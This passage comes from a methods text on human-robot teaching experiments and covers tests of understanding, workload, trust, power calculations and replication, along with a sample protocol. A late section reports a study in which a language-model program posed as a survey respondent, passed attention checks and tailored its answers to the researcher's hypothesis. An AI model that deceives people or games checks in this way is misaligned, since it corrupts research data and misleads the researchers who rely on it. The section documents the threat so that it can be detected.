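In their heat-map experiments, Sanneman and colleagues used two tests of whether people understood a robot's reward. For feature ranking, participants put the features in order of importance to the robot. The researchers scored this order as in the free-response test, by how far its pairwise comparisons overlapped with the robot's. With four goals and no ties, someone who gets $C$ of the six pairs right scores

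$$\text{Feature ranking} = \frac{C}{12 - C}$$

because each wrong pair adds two conflicting comparisons to the combined set. Five correct pairs give 0.71, and three give 0.33. Someone who orders the goals at random scores 0.37 on average, so a score of 0.4 is hardly better than guessing.

The other was the best-demonstration test, which they scored by normalised reward under the robot's weights. Other researchers use a third test, in which participants predict what the robot will do.

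The tests can give different results for the same person. Suppose the search robot has the weights in the first row below and chooses between the direct and careful routes from the first example.

| | Time | Safety checks | Exploration | Resources | Feature ranking | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's actual weights | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% | | Takes the direct route |
| Participant A's estimate | 30% | 28% | 22% | 20% | 1 | Predicts the careful route |
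| Participant B's estimate | 70% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 0.33 | Predicts the direct route |

Participant A has the order of the robot's priorities right but doesn't realise how strongly it favours time. Participant B predicts the route correctly but thinks the robot neglects safety more than it does. Either mistake could lead to bad teaching, and a study that used only one of the tests would miss one of these mistakes.

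Sanneman and Shah used such tests to compare many explanation techniques in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They also varied the number of features in the reward, and found that people understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. Stating the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features, but giving people full or nearly full information was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than any other technique except direct statements. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

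Workload ratings alone would therefore have given a researcher a reason to reject full information, even though direct statements worked well for understanding. But as with the heat maps, participants were not teaching the robot, so the results do not show which technique would help people teach.

### What prediction tests can miss

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested understanding only by asking people to predict how the robot would behave. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car handle a few situations on a motorway. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four possible drives best matched the car's style. The researchers had considered asking people to write down the robot's weights or to drive as the robot would, but thought that people could do neither reliably.

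Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating, and a wrong answer scored minus the rating. This helps detect overconfidence, but it mixes confidence with knowledge. Someone who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so they average −3 if they rate every answer 6 and −1 if they rate every answer 2. An explanation that only made guessers more cautious would raise their scores, so researchers should report accuracy separately.

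The experiment compared different ways of choosing which situations to show. One modeled people as perfect reasoners who would rule out any weights for which the car's drive was not the best possible, so one example was enough. The others modeled people as reasoning more roughly, for instance by not telling apart two drives that look alike. Of the 191 people recruited online, 161 passed an attention check. The best of the rougher models led to significantly higher scores than the perfect-reasoning model (p = 0.025), but Huang and colleagues picked it for this comparison because it had scored highest, which makes the p-value too low. Its scores were not significantly higher than those from a random selection of eight situations (p = 0.23).

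The most useful finding from tests of understanding was that an incomplete set of examples can mislead people. Participants who saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one did worse in merging situations than people who had seen no merging at all, because they assumed the car would always merge in front. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover every strategy, the best model beat random selection, but only narrowly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

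A robot that always proposes the plan it rates highest can mislead its teacher in the same way. A person who has seen it propose ten quick routes through simple buildings may conclude that it never stops for a suspicious object, when it would stop if the detour were shorter. A prediction test would reveal this mistake only if it included a building where the robot does stop.

### When description and prediction disagree

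*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people in two ways. They watched a program control a tank, which had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. At each one, participants predicted the program's choice, then saw what it did along with whatever explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the program made decisions, and the researchers graded these against four basic ideas.

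Seeing both the reward bars and the saliency maps improved participants' descriptions, but no explanation consistently improved their predictions. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the group with none had the highest. Some participants with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", that happened to be right. The group with both also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

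Results varied widely between situations. At four decision points, at least three-quarters of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to help. At others, where the program made a surprising choice, every group did no better than chance. A short prediction test could therefore make explanations look helpful, useless or harmful, depending on which situations the researcher chose.

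Descriptions also revealed an error that predictions could not. The program's reward estimates included large penalties for damaging friendly objects, even when it was about to attack an enemy and would only attack a friend if it had no alternative. Eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the reward bars. The error rarely affected the program's choices, so someone could predict them perfectly without knowing about it. A person teaching a robot needs to find such errors because they may cause bad behaviour in new situations.

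For an experiment on recovery, the best test of understanding is to ask participants for the robot's weights, or at least their order, since this is the knowledge supposed to improve teaching. A prediction test is a good second measure because it shows whether people can apply what they know. It can also show how quickly an explanation works. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a robot in a simulated warehouse described its plan one statement at a time, and participants updated their predictions of its actions as they read.

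### Using understanding to interpret recovery

Once a study has measured both understanding and recovery, the combination narrows down what the explanations did.

| Recovery | Understanding of the robot | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | People used what they learned to teach, or they reported their own values after the robot had learned them |
| Better | No change | The explanations helped people judge the plans, or made their feedback fit the learner's assumptions |
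| No change | Better | The feedback was too limited to express what people knew, or they were already teaching well enough |
| No change | No change | People ignored the messages or misunderstood them |

A short or noisy test of understanding can miss a real improvement. A researcher who finds better recovery but no change in understanding should first check that the test can detect a difference, for example by giving it to a few people who have just read the robot's exact weights.

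Asking people what they were trying to do can also help. In their study with the Franka arm, Merker and colleagues told participants to focus on what the robot did not understand, so participants' mistakes about this after watching a rollout show that the movement did not reliably reveal the problem. Neither a recovery score nor a satisfaction rating could have shown this.

### Effort and preference

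In the same study, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index after each condition. Average workload was 28.1 when the robot simply asked for demonstrations, 28.3 when it first showed its movement, and 25.6 when it named the feature it was unsure about. The differences were not significant (p = 0.480). The published figures imply that, compared with a simple request, naming the feature could have lowered workload by up to about 8 points or raised it by up to about 3. Even with only 12 people, this is fairly good evidence that naming the feature did not add much effort.

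Merker and colleagues had expected explanations to reduce effort, but they point out that people in every condition guided the same arm through the same movement the same number of times. The average demonstration took 17.3 seconds with the simple request, 14.6 after watching the movement and 16.6 with the explanation, and these differences were not significant either. Because the number of demonstrations was fixed, the experiment could not have detected whether explanations save effort by reducing how many people need to give. A study could test this by letting people stop when they are satisfied and measuring how well the robot performs at that point.

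In earlier research, explanations had no consistent effect on workload. Sanneman and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced workload by giving people information they needed, others in which they increased it by giving people more to process, and others in which they made little difference. Researchers can also measure effort without a questionnaire by giving participants a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and checking whether they respond more slowly while reading explanations.

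A low reported workload doesn't mean that people gave good feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants reported a low workload when they rated a robot's behaviour, but their ratings of it differed considerably. A person who clicks "accept" without looking at the map would also report a low workload.

When Merker and colleagues asked participants which condition they preferred overall, five chose the explanation, five chose watching the movement, and two chose the simple request. Those who preferred watching the movement found it easier to correct something concrete, and one described making the smallest possible change to the movement. Those who preferred the explanation wanted to know where to focus their effort. One participant who preferred the simple request said that knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more" about how to correct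 it.

The participants may have been right not to favour explanations clearly, because explanations' advantage in the learned rewards came almost entirely from the weighted learner. This split is therefore weak evidence that people cannot tell which method teaches a robot best. The vote is also too small to settle much, since five out of 12 is consistent with anything from 15% to 72% of similar people preferring explanations.

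People can prefer the same explanations that help them do better on a test of understanding. Alabdulkarim (2022) reports two studies of explanations that describe how different sources of reward affect a program's choices. People who saw these explanations predicted the program's actions more accurately than people who saw other standard explanations, and also found them more satisfying and useful. This is good for designers, because people are more likely to read explanations they like. Researchers still need the prediction test, because satisfaction ratings alone don't show whether an explanation improved understanding.

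### Trust and overtrust

Higher trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. The Michigan studies found that people trusted an adaptive robot more when it started out uninformed, but did not test how accurately the robot had learned their values. An explanation might raise trust because the robot has learned well or because it sounds competent.

To find overtrust, researchers have to compare each person's trust with how well that person's robot performs. Suppose two groups both rate their trust at 5 out of 7 on average. In one group, people whose robots learned well give a 7 and people whose robots learned badly give a 3. In the other, everyone gives a 5. Only the first group would notice that a robot needs more teaching, but researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that the explanations made no difference.

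A more practical question is whether people can tell if their teaching worked. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, note that feedback can leave an agent unchanged or make it worse, for example when there is too little data or preferences conflict. They argue that interfaces should help people assess the change and not only the latest version. With the Franka arm, demonstrations without an explanation made the learned reward slightly worse on average. Researchers could show participants what the robot would do before and after their teaching, without labels, and ask which is better. If people usually choose the later version even when its regret is higher, they trust the results of their teaching too much.

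### Designing the questionnaire

Most ratings of trust and satisfaction use Likert items, which are statements such as "I trust this robot" that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is a set of items that measure the same attitude, and researchers add up the answers. The total is usually more reliable than any single item because an odd reading of one statement affects it less. "The robot understood me" and "the session was short" could both be signs of satisfaction, but they may not belong on the same scale because a person can easily agree with one and not the other.

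If researchers test every questionnaire item separately and report only the ones that favour explanations, they may report an effect that isn't real. With ten independent items and no real effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The average of a single item can also mislead, because on a 7-point scale people may see a bigger difference between 3 and 4 than between 6 and 7. If nearly everyone chooses 6 or 7 without explanations, ratings can hardly rise enough to show that explanations helped.

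Ratings reflect more than the explanation. In Sanneman's thesis experiments, people gave better ratings when more agents shared the work, perhaps because each agent then had a simpler plan. People also change their standards as they gain experience. A participant might give the first robot a 5, then see a much better one and realise the first deserved a 3. Balancing the order of the conditions stops this from favouring one of them, but the same rating can still mean different things. Asking for a direct comparison at the end, as Merker and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem.

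Before relying on a new questionnaire, researchers should check that it predicts something people do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* proposes a questionnaire on explanations and reports that its scores correlated with measures of how well people and agents worked together. That is a good reason to use it in similar tasks, but a teaching study would have to check whether its scores also correlate with recovery.

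### When the question changes the teaching

In the scout game, participants set sliders every two rounds to show what they thought the robots valued. By the third time, they knew that the robots had changing weights and that the researchers cared about them. They may have started looking for signs of those weights in the next proposal and taught differently as a result, even in the group that got no explanations.

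Asking everyone the same questions does not solve the problem, because the questions may affect the groups differently. The invented average cosines below show two ways this could happen.

| What the questions do | No explanation, no questions | No explanation, questions | Explanation, no questions | Explanation, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace part of the explanation | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
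| Make people read the explanation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the explanation improves recovery by 0.08 without questions but by 0.03 with them, so a study that questions everyone would underestimate the explanation's benefit. In the second, the benefit is 0.03 without questions and 0.10 with them, so the same study would overestimate the improvement designers would get unless their robot also quizzed its users.

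Human-factors researchers have long asked people questions in the middle of a task. Sanneman and colleagues describe the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which tests at various points whether someone knows the critical facts about what is happening. There is good evidence that it measures awareness, but researchers using it in a teaching experiment also need to check whether the test affects the robot's learning. In the tank game, participants made 14 predictions and showed no sign of getting better at them. This offers only limited reassurance, because there was no comparison group that skipped the predictions, and prediction accuracy doesn't measure how well people teach.

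The simplest precaution is to ask about the robot's weights only after the last round, when the answers can no longer affect the teaching. But researchers then cannot tell whether people understood the robot before it learned or only afterwards, which was the main uncertainty in the scout game.

To keep that information, a study can ask each person only once, at a randomly chosen point, and use the recovery score from just before the question, so that the question cannot affect the score. With four possible points, each has only a quarter of the participants, so the estimates are less precise. A larger study can instead leave out the questions for a random half of each group and compare recovery between the halves, which directly measures the effect of asking.

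Researchers can also measure people's teaching without interrupting them. They can save every proposal and answer, then calculate how much each answer taught the robot compared with the best answer available at that moment, much as Callaghan and colleagues did with cards. This shows whether people taught better straight after an explanation, but not what they believed about the robot.

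## How many participants are needed, and how should the data be analysed?

Whichever measures a study uses, it needs enough people to distinguish a real improvement from chance. In Mirenzi and Admoni's experiment, the benefit of corrective statements was $d_z$ = 0.30. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 90 people if everyone teaches under both conditions. If each person sees only one condition, detecting $d$ = 0.30 takes about 350 people, and few experiments in human-robot interaction are that large.

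### Working out the number

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and count a difference as significant if p is below 0.05 in a two-sided test, which can detect harm from explanations as well as benefit.

To reach significance, the estimated difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of repeated studies to get that far, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. When everyone goes through both conditions, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ in units of the standard deviation of people's difference scores. Setting $d_z = 2.80/\sqrt{n}$, and adding a small correction because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the data, gives

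$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{d_z^2} + 2$$

With two separate groups of $n$ people, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, so

$$n \text{ per group} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2} + 1$$

| Effect size ($d_z$ or $d$) | Everyone sees both conditions | Each person sees one condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1,600 people | 3,200 per group |
| 0.24 | 140 people | 275 per group |
| 0.30 | 90 people | 175 per group |
| 0.60 | 24 people | 45 per group |
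| 0.90 | 12 people | 21 per group |

These figures are for a single comparison. If a study has two main comparisons and allows for this by testing the stronger one at the 2.5% significance level, it needs about 110 people instead of 90.

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the same improvement in recovery can produce a different $d$ and $d_z$. If $r$ is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions, and the scores vary equally in both,

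$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

At $r$ = 0.5 the two are equal, and a within-participants study needs about a quarter as many people in total as a between-participants study. At $r$ = 0.8 it needs about a tenth as many, and at $r$ = 0 it needs half as many, because each person provides two scores. The correlation is high when some people are consistently better teachers than others. It falls if each block has a new map and new weights, because luck with the map then accounts for more of each score.

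### What small studies can and cannot show

The next table applies the same arithmetic to the three main experiments on explanations, treating each as a simple comparison of two conditions.

| Experiment | People | Effect it had an 80% chance of detecting | Smallest estimate that reaches significance | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merker and colleagues | 12, all conditions | 0.89 | 0.64 | 16% |
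| Yuan and colleagues | 45 per group | 0.60 | 0.42 | 29% |
| Mirenzi and Admoni | 101, all conditions | 0.28 | 0.20 | 85% |

The fourth column shows why significant results from small studies tend to overstate effects, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. If the true effect is 0.30, a study of 12 people can reach significance only if its estimate happens to be at least 0.64, more than double the true effect. Studies with lower estimates are not significant, so researchers and journals are less likely to publish them. Someone who reads only the published results will therefore believe the effect is much larger than it is.

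Even the largest of the three experiments gives an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around the $d_z$ of 0.30 runs from about 0.10 to 0.50. A study designed to detect an effect of 0.10 would need almost 800 people, while one designed to detect 0.50 would need 34. If the true advantage of corrective over average-belief statements on regret is 0.07, an experiment with 101 people had only about a one in ten chance of detecting it.

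Studies of human-robot interaction usually have small samples. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, examined nine recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. The median sample sizes they give for four of these ranged from 21 to 37 people. A study that splits 21 people into two groups can reliably detect only effects of about $d$ = 1.3 or larger, and one with 37 people only effects of about 0.95 or larger. Yet the meta-analyses mostly found small to moderate effects. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, in *Have I Got the Power?*, observed that most papers at recent conferences in the field did not report a power analysis.

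The few attempts to repeat experiments in the field have mostly failed. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team led by Ullman that doubted its own finding from 42 people and repeated the experiment with 140 people and a different robot, 200 people and the same robot, and 396 people online. None of the three repeats reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. Another replication, with 107 people, tested whether a known effect from human-computer interaction also occurred with a humanoid robot, and did not find it. A project in Germany, the United States and Mexico did reproduce a known psychological effect with a robot. Its three teams all worked out their sample sizes in advance and shared their materials, but they could not properly test a second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot, because two of the teams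 lost data.

These replications provide too little evidence to estimate how many findings in the field would replicate, and none was about value learning. Some researchers object that statistical power is the wrong priority, because robots, laboratory space and assistants are expensive, and results may change with the robot, the task or the participants' backgrounds however many people take part. They are right that a large sample does not show whether a result holds in other settings. But when a small study fails to replicate, nobody can tell whether the new setting changed the result or the original result was due to chance.

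### Choosing the effect to plan for

Researchers often take the effect size for a power calculation from an earlier study. If the winner's curse inflated that estimate, the new study will be too small. In the scout game, the difference of 0.2 in τ between brief explanations and none is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which suggests 37 people per group. If the true effect is half as large, a study of that size has only about a 29% chance of detecting it. A large project that repeated 100 psychology studies found effects about half the original size on average, so assuming half is not especially pessimistic.

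A better approach is to plan for the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. Suppose a designer would add explanations only if they raised the cosine between the true and learned weights by at least 0.045, and this cosine has a standard deviation of 0.15. The study should then plan for an effect size of $d$ = 0.045/0.15 = 0.30.

A pilot can help estimate the standard deviation, though not very precisely. If a pilot with 30 people gives an estimate of 0.15, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.20, so the study could need anywhere from 113 to 311 people per group. Researchers can recalculate the standard deviation halfway through the main study, as long as they pool the groups and don't look at the difference between them. They should not keep testing that difference and stop as soon as it is significant, because with five evenly spaced tests this raises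 the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

Researchers can also raise power without recruiting more people. *gaining power (1)*, an online guide to designing user studies, suggests choosing a very narrow group of users, who differ less in knowledge and skill, but notes that the results then apply less widely. For an experiment on teaching, a better option is to have everyone first teach a short block without explanations and include the score from that block in the analysis. If this score correlates with the final score at $r$, the number of people needed is multiplied by $1 - r^2$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 175 people per group to about 132.

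### One condition each, or all of them?

The main problem with showing every participant all the conditions is that they cannot forget an explanation once they have seen it. Someone who has read "I give 60% of the weight to saving time" may look for signs of the robot's weights in a later block that has no explanations.

Researchers use counterbalancing, which means varying the order of the conditions, to deal with practice and fatigue. With three conditions they can use all six possible orders, as Merker and colleagues did. With more conditions, a Williams design avoids having to use every order. For four conditions, these four orders are enough:

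| Order | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each condition appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. Mirenzi and Admoni used this kind of design for five blocks. The robot chose its own questions in two of the blocks, which the published analysis excludes.

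Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over when one condition affects later blocks more than another does. For example, explanations might raise the cosine from 0.80 to 0.88, and people who have seen them might still score 0.86 in a later silent block.

| Order | Silent block | Block with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Silent first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Explanations first | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.88 |

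The study would report a benefit of 0.05 when the real benefit is 0.08. The smaller difference is also harder to detect, so the study would need about 225 people instead of 90. That is still fewer than the 350 needed for separate groups, so a within-participants study can have more power and still get the size of the effect wrong. Researchers can check for this by comparing only each person's first block, since nothing has carried over into it. However, this comparison is between separate groups and has much less power.

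People who see several versions of a robot may also guess what the study is about. If they realise that the researchers expect explanations to help, some will try harder when they get one. This is a bigger problem when one condition has a panel of explanations and another has none than when the conditions look alike, as with the two kinds of understanding statement. In the scout study, the introductory video showed participants only their own group's version of the screen, so they had nothing to compare it with.

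Values can also carry over between blocks. A participant assigned weights that favour safety in one block and time in the next may mix them up. If participants use their own values instead, a robot that influences those values in the first block changes the correct answer for the second.

Separate groups are better for testing whether explanations help at all, if the researchers can recruit enough people, which usually means running the study online. A within-participants design makes more sense for comparing two similar messages, or for studies with a physical robot, where three separate groups of 175 people would take almost 90 working days at six sessions a day. Several laboratories can also share a study, as the teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico did.

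### One outcome at one time

A study with two outcomes, four time points and three pairs of groups has 24 possible comparisons. Researchers should therefore choose one main score, one time point and one comparison before they collect data. For recovery, the natural time point is the end of teaching. A study of how quickly robots learn could instead use the average score over all the rounds.

Researchers can show that they made these choices in advance by preregistering the study, which means uploading the hypotheses, methods, sample size and planned analyses to a public repository before collecting data. They can still run other analyses if they label the results as exploratory. Leichtmann and colleagues found that few studies in human-robot interaction had been preregistered by 2022, though the number had been rising for three years.

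The plan should also include rules for excluding people that do not depend on the outcome, unlike the removal of outliers in the scout study. Rules based on time can be just as bad when participants are in separate groups, because a time limit can remove more people from one group than from another. Mirenzi and Admoni's 100-minute limit was reasonable because everyone went through every condition. Scout games took longer with full explanations than with proposals alone, and their length varied more (a standard deviation of 10.7 minutes against 4.5). If the times follow a bell curve, a 40-minute limit would exclude about a quarter of the full-explanation group and nobody from the proposal-only group.

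### People are the units

A participant who answers 40 proposals provides 40 answers, but they are not worth as much as answers from 40 people. Someone who misreads the map will misread it again and again. Suppose 20 people give 40 answers each, and 20% of the variation in the answers comes from differences between people. For comparing groups, the 800 answers are then worth about

$$\frac{800}{1 + 39 \times 0.2} \approx 91$$

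independent ones. A test that treats all 800 as independent will produce far too many false alarms.

The same applies to tasks and to runs of the learning algorithm. Merker and colleagues ran their learner 100 times on each set of demonstrations, because its results varied by chance, and sensibly used the median as a single score. For their main comparison, they also averaged each person's scores on the two tasks. But when they compared the weighted and ordinary learners on the demonstrations that followed explanations, they reported $t(23)$ = 4.56, which implies that they treated 24 scores from 12 people as independent. In the worst case, where each person's two scores were identical, the correct value would be about $t(11)$ = 3.15 (p ≈ 0.009), which is still significant, though a weaker result might not have been.

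With one score per person, as in most studies with separate groups, an ordinary regression is enough. When each person has several scores, researchers can use a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and tasks vary as well as the average effect of the explanations:

$$y = \mu + \text{condition} + \text{block} + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{task}} + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is the recovery score for one person on one task, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The block term allows for practice and fatigue, $u$ for some people being better teachers, and $v$ for some maps or sets of weights being easier to learn. If people do several tasks in each condition, the model should also let the effect of explanations vary from person to person. In the gaze experiment with the real robot, for example, only people who worked out what the gaze meant taught better with it. A model with the same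 benefit for everyone would understate the uncertainty in the average benefit.

Researchers need more than two or three tasks to estimate how much tasks vary. If they have only two or three, they can include each task as a fixed effect and limit their conclusions to those tasks.

### Showing that two explanations work equally well

Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in recovery between brief and full explanations, but that does not show that the two work equally well. To show that they do, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the positive margin and the other to rule out a difference below the negative margin. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and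 positive margins.

If the margin is 0.1 in τ, half the benefit of brief explanations over none, the scout study does not show equivalence. The published averages and the estimated standard deviation of 0.3 give a 90% interval of about −0.01 to 0.21 for the advantage of full explanations. The study would have shown equivalence with a margin of 0.33, or one pair of goals, but then the 0.2 gained from brief explanations would also count as unimportant.

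Equivalence tests need large samples. With a margin of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 and no true difference, a study needs about 155 people per group for 80% power. A designer who prefers the brief version because it saves time only needs to know that it is not much worse, which takes a single one-sided test and about 112 people per group.

### A protocol for three conditions

The following plan uses the search task from the earlier examples to test whether telling people the robot's main weight helps the robot recover their values. Hoffman and Zhao wrote a primer for researchers who have never run an experiment with people, and it covers the same stages, from the research question to the report.

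1. Compare a silent robot with one that gives the placebic message and one that gives the short message about its main weight. The main comparison is between the short and placebic messages. All three groups use the same learner, and the short message always reports the learner's actual weights.

2. Write eight sets of weights without ties and assign each equally often in every group. Keep the weights on screen throughout. Pay a bonus that depends on the plans the robot chooses after the teaching is over, and don't reveal it until the end.

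3. Have a simulated teacher that makes no mistakes teach each set of weights for 30 rounds. If the robot can't learn one of them, change the proposals or add rounds before recruiting anyone.

4. Run a pilot with 30 people to find confusing instructions, measure how long each round takes and estimate the standard deviation. Ask some of them to guess the robot's weights after reading the placebic message, to confirm that it gives nothing away. Do not use the pilot to estimate the effect of the explanations, and keep its data out of the main analysis.

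5. Set the sample size. For an effect of 0.045 in the cosine and a standard deviation of 0.15, the study needs 176 people per group, or 528 in total, which gives each set of weights to 22 people in each group. At $12 an hour, the rate that Mirenzi and Admoni paid online, half-hour sessions would cost about $3,200 before bonuses and fees.

6. Preregister the main comparison, the sample size, the exclusion rules, the margin for equivalence and the code for the analysis. Test the code on simulated data first.

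7. Have participants choose between a few pairs of plans with no robot involved, and exclude anyone whose choices do not fit their assigned weights. Everyone else teaches a silent robot for 10 rounds as a baseline. Only then does the software assign them to a group at random.

8. Reset the robot and have each participant teach it for 30 rounds, with the buttons locked for the same few seconds in every group. Ask nothing during the teaching. Afterwards, ask for the robot's weights first and then about workload. If someone leaves early, use the robot's estimate at that point as their final score.

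9. Fit one regression, with one row per person, that predicts the final cosine from the group, the baseline score and the assigned set of weights. If the baseline has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score, power rises from 80% to about 90%, and the 95% interval for the main comparison extends about 0.027 on either side. Normalised regret on new plans and the comparisons with the silent group are secondary, with a Holm correction across them.

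10. Decide in advance what each result would mean:

| Short message minus placebic message | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 95% interval entirely above 0 | The information improved recovery, by an amount within the interval |
| 95% interval includes 0, and 90% interval lies within ±0.045 | Any effect is too small to matter to the designer |
| 95% interval includes 0, and 90% interval extends beyond ±0.045 | The study cannot tell |
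| 95% interval entirely below 0 | The information made recovery worse |

11. Report the number of people at every stage and in every group, the average and standard deviation of each score, and all the planned comparisons, whether or not they are significant. Publish the code along with every proposal, message, answer and weight estimate, so that others can run a different learner on the same answers. Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues, in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a standard format for an appendix that holds the details papers often leave out for lack of space.

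## How far do the results carry beyond the laboratory?

A study that follows this protocol can show whether the short message helped 528 people teach a simulated search robot. To conclude that the message would help its own crews, a fire service also has to make two testable assumptions, that firefighters respond to it much as the participants did and that a physical robot in a dangerous building doesn't change how people teach.

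A difference between the study and the fire crew matters only if it changes how much the explanation helps. The average cosines below are invented.

| Who is teaching | No explanation | Explanation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study participants | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| A crew that teaches better in both conditions | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| A crew that spots bad routes unaided | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

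The study's predictions are wrong for both of the first crew's scores but exactly right for the benefit of the explanation. For the second crew, the study overestimates that benefit eightfold. Most research on different participants and settings compares averages, such as whether people trust a physical robot more than a simulated one. Few researchers have varied both the explanation and the setting, which is necessary to find out whether an explanation helps more in one setting than in another.

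### Who takes part

*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Of the reported study locations, 74.6% were in Western countries. Participants were highly educated in 239 of the 270 studies that reported education clearly, and the average age was 24 or under in about a third of the studies that gave one. For 60.9% of studies, the papers did not report participants' experience with computers or robots, so readers cannot tell whether the results came from novices or robotics students.

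Experiments on teaching robots recruit similar kinds of people. Yuan and colleagues gave participants course credit, Bhat and colleagues studied engineering students, and Mirenzi and Admoni recruited paid participants online. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), 26 people taught a robot that guided their choice of demonstrations. All were under 40, and 18 had some or extensive experience with machine learning.

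Prior experience could make an explanation more or less useful. Someone who has trained a model knows what "60% of the weight" means and how to shift it, but may also guess that the robot has weights and test them without being told. The available evidence is about how people rate robots rather than how they teach them. *Social Impressions of the NAO Robot and its Impact on Physiology* (2023) found that prior experience with robots affected how likeable and humanlike people found a small humanoid robot in some conditions, but not how safe they felt.

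People outside the laboratory may also teach less tidily. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested feedback in which people say how much of a task the robot has completed. They ran the study online with 76 people and in a public space with 40 non-experts, who showed a robot how to add toppings to ice cream. The 40 demonstrations followed several different strategies. Some were poor because people struggled with the controls, and others because people were trying things out. A learner that treats every odd movement as a random slip would misinterpret those experiments. Explanations might help such teachers more, because there is more to correct, or less, because the learner would misinterpret the corrections too.

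Researchers can record participants' experience and test whether the benefit depends on it. However, if the benefit differs between the more and less experienced halves of the sample by as much as the average benefit, detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting the benefit itself. An easier first step is to give the message to 20 or 30 firefighters and ask what they would do differently after reading it.

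### Answers written by AI systems

Online panels reach a broader population than a university does, but researchers now have more difficulty knowing who is answering. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to complete surveys as an invented person. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that supported it.

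That shows it can happen, but not how often. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), an April 2026 preprint found likely non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The detection tool had correctly classified all 125 surveys that AI systems completed and all 124 that people completed.

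Prolific, a company that supplies online participants, built the tool and funded the study. Westwood objected that outside researchers cannot check the claims because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so a researcher who recruits less selectively may get worse data.

The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts that fill in surveys automatically. When the researchers had three chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Attention checks still catch careless people and crude scripts, but passing them is no longer good evidence that a participant is human.

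Scripts and chatbots would distort a teaching experiment in opposite directions. Suppose an explanation raises the cosine by 0.08 for people. If 16% of every group are scripts that click at random and gain nothing, the measured benefit falls to 0.067. If the 16% are chatbots that take in every message and gain 0.20, it rises to 0.099. With 1% of either, the error is about 0.001. These studies tested surveys, though, so they don't show how well a chatbot would judge routes on a map for 30 rounds.

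Dishonest people may be a bigger problem than bots. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. They would gain little from an explanation in English, so including their data would make the explanation look less useful than it is.

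Some genuine participants also use AI. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of people said they had used it to answer open-ended questions. This is a bigger problem for tests of understanding that ask for a written description than for tests that ask people to set sliders. Repeating the main comparison with a smaller group in a supervised room would check for all of these problems.

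### Screens and physical robots

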